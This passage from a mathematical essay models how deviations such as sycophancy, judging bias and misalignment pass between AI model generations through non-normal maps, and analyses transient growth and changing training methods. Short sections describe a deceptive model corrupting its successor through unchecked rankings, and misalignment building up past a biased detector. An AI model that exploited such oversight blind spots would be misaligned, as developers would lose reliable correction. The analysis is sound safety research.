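To construct P, we must know A, and therefore how the chain will develop, but we can decide how bad each trait is before we know anything about A. Kinetic energy is a similarly independent measure in fluid mechanics. *Resistive tearing* (2024), a study of plasmas, states that its growth calculations assume a meaningful norm, such as one representing energy. *Krylov methods for large-scale dynamical systems* (2023) also starts its analysis of non-normal growth with a "suitable inner product". Values have no agreed equivalent, but there are at least three candidates.

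One measure is the loss as judged by the model's principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. If they regard the intended values as best, the loss is zero at the reference point and never negative. Close to that point, a smooth loss is approximately xᵀHx, where H is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The loss can rise from one generation to the next exactly when H − AᵀHA has a negative eigenvalue. We constructed P so that P − AᵀPA has none, but H − AᵀHA might. For H = I, the loss can rise exactly when the largest singular value of A exceeds one, in line with a lemma in *Data-driven optimal control via linear programming* (2023). Two principals with different priorities have different matrices H, so the same chain could get worse in one principal's judgment while improving in the other's.

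Deviations could also be measured by expected harm, which depends on what people use the models for. Too much of a trait may do a different amount of harm than too little, and no measure of the form xᵀHx can reflect that difference. The harm per unit of deviation may also rise as models become more capable. If it rises by 20% per generation, a deviation that shrinks by 10% per generation still does 8% more harm each generation. This can happen even under a normal map, so evaluators should distinguish it from transient growth.

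The third is the distance to the point where correction fails. *Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations* (Polyak, Shcherbakov and Smirnov, 2018) gives a similar reason for studying temporary peaks, which is that they can carry a system out of its basin of attraction. But this distance can also be measured in a way that includes a forecast. Suppose, as before, that correction fails beyond a length of 1, and that a chain starts with a third of a unit of judging bias. Its starting length puts it a third of the way to failure, and the length later rises to 0.90. If we measured a deviation by the greatest length it will ever reach, the chain would be at 0.90 from the start. That measure can never rise, for much the same reason that the P-size cannot.

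Measures with a built-in forecast help a developer decide whether to repair generation 0, but to decide whether generation 6 is safe to deploy, the developer needs to know how bad generation 6 is.

### When the growth is real

Suppose developers use each model's rankings only to train its successor, and nobody else relies on them. Judging bias then does no harm in itself, so its weight is zero. In the worked example, the first model does no harm, but the model in generation 6 has 2.69 units of sycophancy and flatters its users more than the first model did. Harm therefore grows whatever positive weight we put on sycophancy. Because the ratio of later harm to initial harm is infinite, evaluators should report the peak harm per unit of judging bias instead.

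The sceptic could reply that the judging bias was harmful all along because it would cause sycophancy. But this counts the harm before it happens, so also counting it when it reaches the users of generation 6 would count it twice.

Now suppose that schools also use each model to mark exams, and that one unit of judging bias does as much harm there as six units of sycophancy. Adding the two harms gives 6.0 in generation 0, 5.8 in generation 1, 5.5 in generation 2 and 4.3 in generation 6. Sycophancy rises as before, but the total harm falls from the start. The sceptic is right in this case, because the initial deviation was already worse than anything it led to, and the unweighted length grew because it gave judging bias too little weight.

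Many chains may fall between these cases, since a developer might use a model for training and also sell it as a judge. With the square-root measure, evaluators would only need to agree on whether the weight is above or below 3.8, not on its exact value.

The objection is much weaker if a single trait grows. Polyak and his coauthors study sequences in which each value depends on several earlier ones, as a model's sycophancy might if developers trained the model on material from its last three predecessors. In one of their examples, each new value is 2 times the last value, minus 1.33 times the one before, plus 0.30 times the one before that. All three eigenvalues are ⅔, so the sequence eventually decays to zero. But starting from 0, 0 and 1, it first rises to 2, 2.67, 2.96 and 2.96. Changing the units of sycophancy multiplies every value by the same number, so the sequence still nearly triples.

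This inheritance rule is strange because it exaggerates recent changes. Polyak and colleagues show that a peak is possible only if the absolute values of the coefficients add up to more than one. A model that averaged its last three predecessors could never be more sycophantic than all of them.

### What theorems about retraining assume

Some theorems about generative models that train repeatedly on their own output require the map's norm or its Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two points) to be below one. Either condition rules out growth in the norm that the theorem uses, but a condition on eigenvalues does not. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves convergence in some settings where the usual contraction argument does not apply, and such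 results do not rule out temporary growth.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, use a norm condition. In their set-up, each round of training combines a fixed set of real data with λ synthetic examples for every real one. Let

q = λ(1 + Lε/α).

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model the developers could train, α is a lower bound on the curvature of the training objective at that model, and L limits how much the curvature changes with the data. If q is below ½, the largest singular value of the linearised map is at most q/(1 − q), which is below one. With a perfect best model (ε = 0) and one synthetic example for every four real ones, it is at most ⅓, so each round removes at least two thirds of a small error.

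This rules out temporary growth in the ordinary distance between the models' parameters, but deviations in traits can still grow. Suppose a model has two parameters, with errors u and v, and each round multiplies u by 0.9 and v by 0.8. The norm of this map is 0.9. If excess sycophancy equals u − 10v and judging bias equals v, the traits follow the worked example exactly. An error of u = 10 and v = 1 appears as one unit of judging bias and no excess sycophancy. After one round, the parameter error falls from 10.05 to 9.04, while the trait deviation grows from 1 to 1.28.

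The formula that Bertrand and colleagues derive for the linearised map also implies that, under a suitable measure, no parameter error can grow for any finite λ, even one well above ½. The map is (C + λF)⁻¹λF, where C is the curvature of the training objective on real data and F is its curvature on the model's own samples. The suitable measure of an error x is √(xᵀ(C + λF)x). Errors can't grow because the map's eigenvectors are orthogonal under this measure and its eigenvalues are at least 0 and below 1. Unlike P, this measure has a meaning of its own, since its square is proportional to how far a slightly wrong model falls short of the best score on the training mixture. But a rare, harmful behaviour may barely affect that score, so this is a poor measure of harm.

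Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study many models that train on one another's output. They form a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is βᵢwᵢⱼ, where βᵢ limits how strongly model i responds to errors in its synthetic data and wᵢⱼ is the share of that data that comes from model j. Their main theorem requires the spectral radius of this matrix to be below one. To prove it, they choose a norm in which errors contract and then convert back to ordinary length, which introduces an uncomputed constant. This constant plays the same role as the square root of P's condition number, so their bound allows temporary growth, but it does not affect their long-run rate of convergence. They also give a stricter condition, that the product of the largest βᵢ and the norm of the matrix of shares is below one, which rules out growth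 in ordinary length for small errors.

Suppose that 50 models, including model 1 itself, take all their synthetic data from model 1. Let every βᵢ be 0.8, and suppose errors spread as strongly as the bounds allow. The spectral radius is 0.8, so the main theorem applies, but the stricter condition fails because the norm of the matrix of shares is √50, or about 7.1. An error of 1 in model 1 becomes an error of 0.8 in all 50 models after one round. The total length of the error vector rises from 1 to 5.7, then falls by a fifth per round. The error in the worst model falls from the start, from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. For someone who uses just one of the models, the worst-model measure may be the right one. But if each model has its own users, harm adds up across the 50 models, so the growth in total length reflects a real increase in harm.

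## How likely is a map between AI generations to behave this way?

Published experiments on chains have mostly measured the diagonal of the transmission map, so we don't know how strong its couplings are or which way they run. We can start by assuming the couplings are random, a case mathematicians understand well, and then ask which features of AI training would make a real map differ from a random one.

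### Coupling without a pattern

Suppose there are n traits and every entry of A, including the diagonal, is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation g/√n. When n is large, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius g around zero, so the spectral radius is close to g.

When this map acts on a deviation of length 1 in a random direction, each new coordinate is a sum of many small random terms and has standard deviation g/√n. With n coordinates, the new length is about g, so a typical deviation shrinks in every stable chain. But the largest singular value is close to 2g, so if g is between 0.5 and 1, some deviations grow in the first generation even though all of them eventually die out.

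For later generations we need the singular values of Aᵏ. Alexeev, Götze and Tikhomirov (2010), in *Asymptotic distribution of singular values of powers of random matrices*, found the average of the pth power of their squares when g = 1 and n is large. It is the number of ways to choose p items from kp + p, divided by kp + 1. With p = 1 this average is exactly 1, so for general g the typical growth factor after k generations is gᵏ. When p is large, the largest singular values dominate the average, and its pth root tends to (k + 1)ᵏ⁺¹/kᵏ. The worst-case factor is therefore

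‖Aᵏ‖ ≈ gᵏ √((k + 1)ᵏ⁺¹/kᵏ),

provided that no singular value lies far above the rest, which holds for normally distributed entries. Setting k = 1 gives back 2g.

| g | Largest growth factor | Generation of the peak | Typical factor in that generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.66 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | 9 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 49 | 0.61 |

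At g = 0.9, the worst deviation slightly more than doubles, then falls back below its starting size by generation 19. Larger growth requires very weak damping and a long chain. At g = 0.99, the worst deviation reaches only 4.8 times its starting size after ten generations.

These figures hold whether we use the same random map every time or draw a new one. *On Words of non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (2019) shows that, for normally distributed entries, the distribution of the product's singular values depends only on how many matrices we multiply, not on whether they are copies of one matrix or independent draws. *Product of Ginibre matrices* (Penson and Życzkowski, 2011) gives explicit formulas for this distribution when the draws are independent.

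With g = 0.9 and normally distributed entries, the share of starting directions in which a deviation grows in the first generation falls from about 26% with 10 traits to about 6% with 100 and less than one in a million with 1,000.

*What drives transient behaviour in complex systems?* (Grela, 2017) reports the same pattern in systems that change continuously. If all variables have damping μ and random couplings of overall strength σ, a large system is stable when μ exceeds σ, but some deviation grows at first unless μ exceeds 1.41σ. At μ = 1.2σ, by Grela's formula, 4.5% of starting directions grow immediately with two variables and less than 0.01% with ten. When μ is between σ and 1.41σ, adding variables makes it more likely that some deviation grows at first, but less likely that a randomly chosen one does.

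An average over starting directions can therefore hide growth completely. *Universal transient behavior in large dynamical systems on networks* (Tarnowski, Neri and Vivo, 2019) gives the average squared size for a large random system of this kind as e^(−2μt) I₀(2σt), where I₀ is a modified Bessel function. This average falls from the start in every stable system. Even at the edge of instability, where μ = σ and the slowest eigenvalue gives no decay, it drops to 9% of its initial value by time 10/σ.

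### Influence that runs in one direction

A map with a pattern can behave very differently from a random one. Ransford's 32-trait matrix has a spectral radius of 0.995 and can enlarge a deviation by at most 25% in one generation, while a large random map with the same spectral radius can almost double it. But over successive generations, growth peaks at a factor of just over a million for Ransford's matrix, compared with about 10 for the random map.

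Random maps and Ransford's matrix differ after the first step. Growth continues only if each generation produces a deviation that the next one amplifies. A random map turns its most amplified deviation into one that points in an essentially random direction, and deviations in random directions shrink. In Ransford's matrix, a deviation in one trait produces a deviation in a neighbouring trait, which then produces one in the next neighbour.

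Grela separates the part of a matrix that causes growth from the part that sets the eigenvalues. If we allow complex numbers, rotating the coordinates can make any matrix triangular, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and one-way couplings above it. In Grela's random matrices, the eigenvalues and couplings vary independently, so strengthening the couplings doesn't change the eigenvalues.

In a two-variable example, the eigenvalues are −1 and −2, and the first variable feeds the second with strength α. At α = 1, the squared size of the state, averaged over all starting points, falls steadily. At 3.8 it still never rises, but it almost levels off for a while. At 6 it dips and then temporarily exceeds its initial value. Grela also simulated a nonlinear version, in which the basin of attraction shrank considerably as α increased.

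One-way couplings between individual variables are not enough to produce this behavior. Tarnowski and colleagues also studied random networks in which two variables almost never affect each other directly in both directions. If all variables decay at the same rate, the average squared size depends on the couplings only through a single measure of their average strength. Influence can still return to its source by a longer route, and these loops limit how strong the couplings can be before the system becomes unstable.

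Suppose instead that we can rank the traits so that each one affects only those below it. For example, a chain might have 100 traits that each keep 0.9 of their deviation per generation, with random couplings of standard deviation 0.05 between traits. If every trait can affect every other, the spectral radius is about 1.4 and the chain is unstable. If each trait affects only those below it, the spectral radius is exactly 0.9 and the chain is stable, but even a typical starting deviation grows to about 1.5 times its original size by generation 5 and 2.9 times by generation 10.

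Slower decay also raises the peak more when influence between traits runs one way. If decay is already slow, halving its rate multiplies the peak by about 1.4 for a random map. For a one-way sequence of equally persistent traits, it multiplies the peak by about 2 with two traits and about 4 with three.

### Food webs and microbes

Ecologists have studied this question for large communities of species. Their models suit chains in which each trait mostly reproduces itself, because every species has its own damping and the couplings come on top. Tang and Allesina (2014), in *Reactivity and stability of large ecosystems*, derived the average self-damping that a random community needs for stability, and the higher level it needs to prevent any initial growth. They checked both thresholds by generating 1,000 matrices for each setting. With 250 species, a 20% chance that any pair interacts and interaction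 strengths of standard deviation 1, their criteria give approximately these values:

| Type of interaction | Damping needed for stability | Damping needed to prevent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent effects in each direction | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Predator and prey | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Mixture of mutualism and competition | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Communities between the two thresholds are stable but reactive. The gap between the thresholds widens in absolute terms as the number of species increases. In predator-prey communities, the gap is also wide relative to the damping needed for stability. More prey helps predators, while more predators harms prey, and this negative feedback stabilises the system more than it prevents the temporary growth of disturbances.

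The gap nearly disappears in large communities whose species help one another on average. Yang, Coyte and colleagues (2023), in *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability*, likewise found that when all interactions were mutualistic, communities were stable but reactive under only a narrow range of conditions. If faults in AI models mostly reinforced each other, temporary growth would therefore be a sign that the chain was close to lasting instability.

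Yang and colleagues also examined data from seven microbial communities. All six natural communities were reactive, but the seventh, which researchers had assembled, was not. This suggests that reactivity is common, though the communities had only four or five types of microbe each.

In a chain where each trait keeps a fraction a of its deviation per generation, and random couplings of standard deviation s/√n connect the traits, the spectral radius is close to a + s. When s is much smaller than a, the largest singular value is close to a + 1.41s. With a = 0.8, the chain is stable up to s = 0.2, and some deviation can grow once s exceeds about 0.14. Even at s = 0.19, where the spectral radius is 0.99, no deviation grows by more than about 8% in one generation. Random coupling between persistent traits therefore causes less growth than the first table suggests, because the traits in that table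 kept almost none of their deviation.

Säterberg, Jonsson and colleagues (2019) show in *A potential role for rare species in ecosystem dynamics* that when a disturbance affects all species equally on average, the median initial rate of recovery is the average of the species' self-damping terms and does not depend on the couplings between species. The worst case depends strongly on those couplings, so an ecologist would learn almost nothing about it from the median.

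In a chain, couplings affect the typical response because a whole generation passes before the next measurement. In the worked example of sycophancy and judging bias, the typical growth factor over one generation is 1.11 with the coupling and 0.85 without it.

Tang and Allesina treat random matrices as a baseline, since real food webs are clearly not random. AI training has a definite order of operations, so random matrices are only a baseline there too.

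### Where AI training could create one-way coupling

The worked example assumed that judging bias increases sycophancy but not the reverse. This could be roughly true in practice if evaluators correct each successor's answers before it judges anything.

One-way coupling is most plausible when a developer maintains a separate series of judge models. If each judge trains the next judge and scores the assistant's answers, while no assistant helps to train a judge, the lower-left part of A is exactly zero. This separation removes the feedback that could make the chain unstable, but strong coupling from judge to assistant could still cause large temporary growth.

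When the same model produces both answers and rankings, the coupling is less likely to be purely one-way, because both depend on the same weights and training that changes one could change the other. Zhao and Zhong's measurements do not establish how strong this effect is, since they concern favourite colours rather than a training pipeline.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's Alignment Drift Hypothesis concerns a related danger. The hypothesis is that if developers' measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, an initially aligned system will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if the developers select for apparent alignment. One of their toy models represents gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments. In this model, a misalignment detector becomes more biased during training, so misalignment can build up undetected.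 Clymer and his co-authors think the hypothesis is probably false of current systems.

We can read Clymer and colleagues' model as one-way coupling, although they do not describe it that way, by treating detector bias as the upstream deviation and misalignment as the expressed one. But the bias in their model grows, whereas transient growth in a stable chain requires the bias to fade eventually.

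The following table shows how much this matters. Each model passes on 0.9 of its misalignment, and each unit of detector bias adds one unit of misalignment to the next model. The chain starts with one unit of detector bias and no misalignment. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Clymer and colleagues.

| Bias passed on per generation | Misalignment in generation 2 | Generation 5 | Generation 20 | Eventual level |
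|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 2.63 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 4.10 | 8.78 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 1.95 | 4.57 | 16.9 | no limit |

In the first row, developers might be removing some of the detector's bias by retraining it on fresh human judgements, while in the second they keep using the same biased detector. After two generations the three chains look much alike, but only the first will recover. An early rise in misalignment could therefore be the start of either transient growth or permanent drift. The chains differ most clearly in the detector's bias, which someone evaluating the models' behaviour may not be measuring.

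### Non-normal updates within one training run

Non-normal maps occur in machine learning, although the best-studied ones describe training steps rather than generations of models. Ghosh (2026), in *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, analysed how a small error in a network's state changes from one update to the next. The map is normal for plain gradient descent, but generally non-normal with momentum, which carries part of each update into later ones, or with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

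Ghosh trained a network with 241 parameters for 600 steps on an artificial regression task. The learning rate was about 1.7 times the usual stability limit, and the training loss spiked nine times between steps 15 and 95. Ghosh computed the spectral radius of the update map and the condition number κ of its eigenvectors every five steps.

| | Unstable phase | Stable phase |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number κ | mostly 50 to 500 | mostly 10 to 30 |
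| Spectral radius | 1.00 to 1.04 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Unlike the spectral radius, the condition number κ distinguished the two phases. A second run with more momentum gave a similar separation in κ, but the spectral radius also rose, to a peak of 1.28. When Ghosh repeated the original experiment from five random starting points, after a gentler warm-up, the sharp spikes did not occur and κ stayed between 30 and 100. The repeat therefore did not test whether κ separates stable from unstable training. Its κ values also overlap with those from the original unstable phase, so you could not tell from a κ of 80 which phase a network was in.

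The condition number was not an especially early warning sign either. It gave no warning of the first two spikes, whereas a standard measure of the loss's curvature had crossed its threshold by about step 10.

Ghosh's theory uses the bound κρᵏ from earlier, which limits the size of any growth but does not predict when it will happen. The spectral radius in the experiment was at or slightly above one, so the run was not a clear case of temporary growth under a stable map. Ghosh conjectures that such growth is linked to loss spikes.

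The choice of units also affects how much an error appears to grow. Ghosh gives a one-parameter example with momentum in which the spectral radius is 0.949 but an error can grow by a factor of 5.1 in one step. That figure combines errors in the parameter and the momentum, which have different units. If we measure momentum by the change it causes in the parameter, the largest one-step factor falls to 1.43, so most of the original figure came from the units.

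These results are a reason not to assume that maps in machine learning are normal, but they provide little evidence about inheritance between models. A transmission map connects the traits of finished models, and a disturbance that grows for thirty optimiser steps may have disappeared by the end of training.

### Would anything find the worst direction?

The random-matrix results are reassuring only if a chain's initial deviation is unrelated to its map. Grela points out that the extreme case amounts to choosing an initial deviation that depends on the matrix. In AI development, the deviation and the map may well be related, because the same training process creates a model's faults and determines which of them its successor inherits.

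Random search would rarely find the deviation that grows most in a large random map. With 100 traits and g = 0.9, the fastest-growing of 1,000 randomly chosen deviations grows by about 10% in one generation, while the largest possible growth is about 80%. An optimiser that could measure the effect of each adjustment would do much better, but it would need an objective that favours growth.

Ordinary screening could be part of that reason. Suppose, in the worked example, that a model has about 0.71 units each of sycophancy and judging bias, so that its total deviation is 1. Developers remove the sycophancy but miss the judging bias. The total deviation falls by 29%, but the deviation in generation 6 falls by only 16%, from 2.29 to 1.91, because the remaining judging bias is almost the fastest-growing direction. This fits Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training on approval concentrates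 errors where reviewers miss them.

Selection could also favour the upstream fault directly. If developers choose between judge models by how much people like the resulting assistants, and people like flattery, they may choose a judge biased towards flattery. Also scoring the assistants for sycophancy would create selection against that bias. The direction of selection depends on what developers measure and cannot be inferred from the spectrum of A.

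Corrupting the chain is hard for an adversary when coupling is random but easy when it runs one way. In the worked example, pure judging bias grows almost as much as the exact worst mixture, so an adversary would not need to estimate A. They would only need to know that the models' rankings shape their successors and that evaluators check answers more carefully than rankings. A deceptive model that helped to train its successor might know both.

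## What if each generation changes the map or adds errors of its own?

Developers rarely train two generations in the same way. They replace datasets, judges and written guidelines, as Anthropic did when it published a new constitution for Claude, and every training run can introduce faults that the previous model did not have. To allow for both, let Aₖ be the map that produces generation k, and let e(k) be the fresh error in that generation. The rule becomes

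x(k) = Aₖ x(k−1) + e(k).

If no generation adds errors of its own, the deviation in generation k is the product Aₖ … A₂A₁ applied to x(0). This product might not shrink, even if each map would be stable when repeated forever.

### Normal maps in any order

Each map stretches a vector by at most its norm, so

‖Aₖ … A₂A₁‖ ≤ ‖Aₖ‖ × … × ‖A₂‖ × ‖A₁‖.

The norm of a normal map equals its spectral radius. If every map is normal and has a spectral radius of at most 0.9, then at most 0.9ᵏ of the deviation remains after k generations. This bound holds regardless of the order of the maps or the directions of their eigenvectors.

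The maps' spectral radii need a common upper bound below one for the deviation to vanish. If they were 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, every deviation would shrink in every generation, but half of the original deviation could remain forever.

The maps must also be normal under the same measure of size. In an appendix to *Stochastic forcing of the linearized Navier-Stokes equations*, Farrell and Ioannou show that the measures that make a given system normal are the weighted sums of the squared amplitudes of its eigenvectors. Two maps with different eigenvectors therefore usually need different measures, and changing the units to make one map normal may not make the next one normal.

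### Two stable maps that diverge together

Let A have rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Its transpose Aᵀ has rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both maps have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. If developers used just one of them, no deviation could grow by more than a factor of 2.12, and from generation 5 onwards every deviation would be smaller than at the start.

Suppose that in odd generations, developers use a model's rankings to train its successor's answers, so judging bias adds to sycophancy, as in A. In even generations, they use the model's conversations to train its successor's judgement, so sycophancy adds to judging bias, as in Aᵀ. The chain starts with one unit of judging bias.

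| Generation | Map just applied | Sycophancy | Judging bias | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 2 | Aᵀ | 1 | 4.25 | 4.37 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 2.13 | 9.25 |
| 4 | Aᵀ | 4.5 | 19.1 | 19.6 |

If developers repeat the same one-way coupling, it is harmless in the long run, because the expressed deviation never returns to the trait that produced it. If they alternate the direction of the coupling, the deviation feeds back into that trait.

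Every two generations apply the matrix AᵀA, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of A, here 4.49 and 0.014. The worst deviation therefore grows by a factor of 4.49 every two generations and about 1,800 in ten. Because AᵀA is symmetric, its norm equals its largest eigenvalue, so the amplification factor after 2m generations is exactly the largest singular value of A raised to the power 2m. Alternating any map with its transpose makes some deviation grow without limit exactly when the map's largest singular value exceeds one, which is also the condition for growth in the first generation under the map alone. The growth continues because A turns its most amplified starting deviation into a different mixture of traits, and Aᵀ turns that mixture back into the first one, enlarging it again.

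An exact transpose is unlikely in practice, but a weak reversal can be enough. Let the two traits keep fractions a and b of themselves, with a coupling c from the second trait to the first in odd generations and a coupling d in the opposite direction in even ones. If both couplings are positive, multiplying the two maps and looking for an eigenvalue of 1 shows that the chain diverges when

cd > (1 − a²)(1 − b²).

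The worked example has persistences of 0.9 and 0.8 and a coupling of 1. With these values, a reverse coupling of just over 0.068 in every second generation makes the chain unstable.

Switching methods less often can prevent divergence. If developers alternate between the worked example's map and its transpose every m generations, the chain diverges exactly when ‖Aᵐ‖ exceeds one, which is true for every m up to 21. They would have to keep each method for at least 22 generations, which is also how long the repeated map takes to bring every deviation below its starting size.

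If developers toss a coin in each generation to choose between the two maps with eigenvalue 0.5, instead of alternating them regularly, a typical deviation still grows by about 31% per generation in the long run. For the large random maps considered earlier, drawing a new map in each generation had no such effect.

Farrell and Ioannou (1996), in *Generalized stability theory part II*, showed how variation over time can turn transient growth into lasting instability. In one of their examples, random fluctuations in the wind destabilise a simplified three-layer model of the atmosphere.

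Changing the map between generations can also stabilize a chain. If one method doubles sycophancy and cuts judging bias to a tenth, while another does the reverse, repeating either one would make the chain diverge. Alternating them reduces both deviations to a fifth of their size every two generations.

### The joint spectral radius

Suppose that developers choose each generation's map from a fixed set S. The joint spectral radius of S is the fastest long-run growth per generation that any sequence of choices can produce:

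ρ(S) = the limit, as k grows, of (the largest ‖Aₖ … A₁‖ over all choices from S)^(1/k).

Gian-Carlo Rota and Gilbert Strang introduced the joint spectral radius in the early 1960s. *Computationally efficient approximations of the joint spectral radius* explains that it describes the worst case over all possible variations in time. If it is below one, every sequence of maps eventually removes every deviation. If it is above one, some sequence makes a deviation grow without limit, although the developers may never choose that sequence.

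A value below one also means that there is a single measure of size by which every map in the set shrinks every deviation. No reweighting of the traits gives such a measure for A and Aᵀ above, because preventing growth under A requires counting a unit of judging bias as at least 2.67 units of sycophancy, and preventing it under Aᵀ requires the reverse.

In some cases the joint spectral radius is easy to find. *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices* notes that for symmetric matrices it is the largest of the individual spectral radii. The same is true if all the matrices are upper triangular. So if developers can rank the traits such that influence always runs down the list, they can vary the strength of the couplings within fixed limits without making a stable chain unstable, as long as each trait's persistence stays below a common ceiling under one. Deviations can still grow temporarily.

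If the set contains the transpose of every map in it, the joint spectral radius equals the largest norm of any map, and alternating that map with its transpose attains it. For A and Aᵀ, this gives 2.12. *Finiteness Property of a Bounded Set of Matrices with Uniformly Sub-Peripheral Spectrum* (2011) credits Plischke and Wirth with the general result that, for such sets, some repeating sequence attains the joint spectral radius.

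The joint spectral radius is very hard to calculate in general. *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015) describes a proof by Tsitsiklis and Blondel that, even for two matrices, no algorithm can approximate it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Blondel and Tsitsiklis also proved in 2000 that no algorithm can always decide whether the joint spectral radius of a finite set of rational matrices exceeds 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) extended this result to pairs of matrices with only positive entries.

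Yet a computer can approximate the value to any desired precision, as *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system* (2022) points out. For any length n, the joint spectral radius lies between two numbers that we can calculate from all products of n maps:

- the largest spectral radius of any such product, raised to the power 1/n
- the largest norm of any such product, raised to the power 1/n

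If the true value is exactly 1, closer approximations may never settle whether it is slightly above.

This difficulty doesn't arise for a chain of 20 generations, because the chain is finite. With two known training methods there are about a million possible sequences, and a computer can check them all. With ten methods there are 10²⁰, too many to check exhaustively, but developers could still check the few they were considering. They would first need to measure all ten maps, which would probably be harder than the computation.

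### A constant bias

This case uses the fixed map from the worked example, but each generation also adds errors. Suppose human reviewers always reward the same slight bias in a model's rankings, so every generation adds one unit of judging bias to what it inherits. The chain starts at the reference point.

If each generation adds one unit of judging bias, the bias settles at 5 units, where the new unit replaces what fades (v = 0.8v + 1). Sycophancy then settles at 50 units (u = 0.9u + 5). In general, a constant error e in each generation leads to a deviation of (I − A)⁻¹e. For a one-way coupling c, the expressed deviation per unit of upstream error is c/((1 − a)(1 − b)).

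To keep sycophancy below 1 unit in the long run, the developers must therefore limit the judging bias added in each generation to less than 0.02 units. Adding one unit of sycophancy directly in each generation would lead to only 10 units of sycophancy in the long run. The most damaging mixture of constant errors produces a deviation 51 times its own size. This factor is the reciprocal of 0.0195, the size of the change that could destabilise the map.

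A spectral radius below one guarantees that the deviation stops growing, but the models may still end up far from the intended values. The deviation also levels off slowly. Sycophancy reaches 7.3 units in generation 5, 20.5 in generation 10 and 38.4 in generation 20, so someone who watched only the first ten models could easily conclude that it would rise forever.

### Random errors

New errors may also vary in direction. Suppose each generation adds independent random errors to the two traits, each with mean zero and variance 1. The average deviation over many chains stays at zero, but individual chains spread out around that average.

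Let U and V be the long-run variances of sycophancy and judging bias, and let C be their covariance. Each must stay the same from one generation to the next, which gives three equations:

- V = 0.64V + 1, so V = 2.78.
- C = 0.72C + 0.8V, so C = 7.94.
- U = 0.81U + V + 1.8C + 1, so U = 95.1.

The last equation comes from squaring 0.9u + v and adding the variance of the new error. Without the coupling, it would be U = 0.81U + 1, so U would be 5.3. The coupling therefore multiplies the variance of sycophancy by 18 and its typical size (the standard deviation) by about 4, from 2.3 to 9.8.

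The variance takes many generations to build up if every chain starts at the reference point:

| Generation | Variance of sycophancy, coupled | Variance of sycophancy, uncoupled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 88 | 5.2 |
| Long run | 95 | 5.3 |

In this table, the map and the size of the fresh errors stay the same in every generation. The variance rises because each model inherits the effects of more past errors than its predecessor.

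In matrix form, the long-run covariance matrix M satisfies M = AMAᵀ + I. This is the discrete Lyapunov equation from the discussion of units, with A and Aᵀ exchanged. Farrell and Ioannou's 1993 paper uses the continuous-time versions of both equations. One ranks errors by how much variance they cause, and the other ranks the resulting patterns by how much variance they contain. For a normal system the two rankings identify the same patterns, but in the worked example they differ. About 98% of the total variance comes from errors in the direction (0.18, 0.98), which is almost pure judging bias, and about 98% of it appears in the direction (0.996, 0.085), which is almost pure sycophancy. Developers would therefore miss the main source of the variance if they looked for it in the trait that varied most.

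### Noise in stable flows

Farrell and Ioannou wanted to know whether random forcing could excite the growing directions in a flow between plates. It might not, because only a few disturbances grow a lot and most others decay. They applied random forcing to the linearised equations at Reynolds numbers up to 5000, where every eigenvalue is stable, and calculated the average energy of the resulting disturbances.

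In a fluid at rest, whose equations are normal, this energy is proportional to the Reynolds number R. In a moving fluid, it grows approximately as R^1.5 for disturbances that vary along the flow, and as R³ at high R for vortices that are uniform along it. Doubling R therefore multiplies the energy by about 2 in the fluid at rest, 2.8 for the varying disturbances and 8 for the uniform vortices. The R³ growth arises because accumulation and transient growth multiply, as they do with steady forcing. Accumulation contributes a factor of order R and transient growth a factor of order R². Most of the extra energy comes from the background flow.

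Weaker damping has much the same effect in the worked example. If the traits keep 0.95 and 0.90 of their deviations each generation instead of 0.9 and 0.8, the variance of sycophancy rises from 95 to 701, a factor of 7.4. Without the coupling, the variance would roughly double.

Random errors thus produce deviations in the dangerous direction without any adversary or selection, provided that they have some component along it. The size of the errors matters just as much. If fresh errors in judging bias have a standard deviation of 0.01, the sycophancy they cause has a standard deviation of only 0.09.

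### False signs of a tipping point

Scientists who study lakes, climate and other complex systems often look for early warnings of a tipping point, where a stable state becomes unstable. As the leading eigenvalue approaches the stability boundary, the system recovers more slowly from each disturbance, its variance rises, and successive measurements become more alike. For a single trait with persistence a and new errors of variance 1 in each generation, the variance is 1/(1 − a²) and the correlation between successive generations is a, so we can use either one to measure how close the system is to instability.

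These formulas give the wrong answer when two traits are coupled. In the worked example, the long-run correlation between sycophancy in successive generations is 0.983. An evaluator who fitted a one-trait model would conclude that deviations take 42 generations to halve, but the slowest part of the true map takes 6.6. Using the variance of 95 instead of the correlation would give a persistence of 0.995.

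Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman (2015) proved a general version of this for continuous-time systems in *Resilience, reactivity and variability*. They converted the strongest response to random disturbances into a recovery rate, and showed that it lies between the worst initial rate and the long-run rate. These rates are equal for normal systems but can differ by orders of magnitude for non-normal ones.

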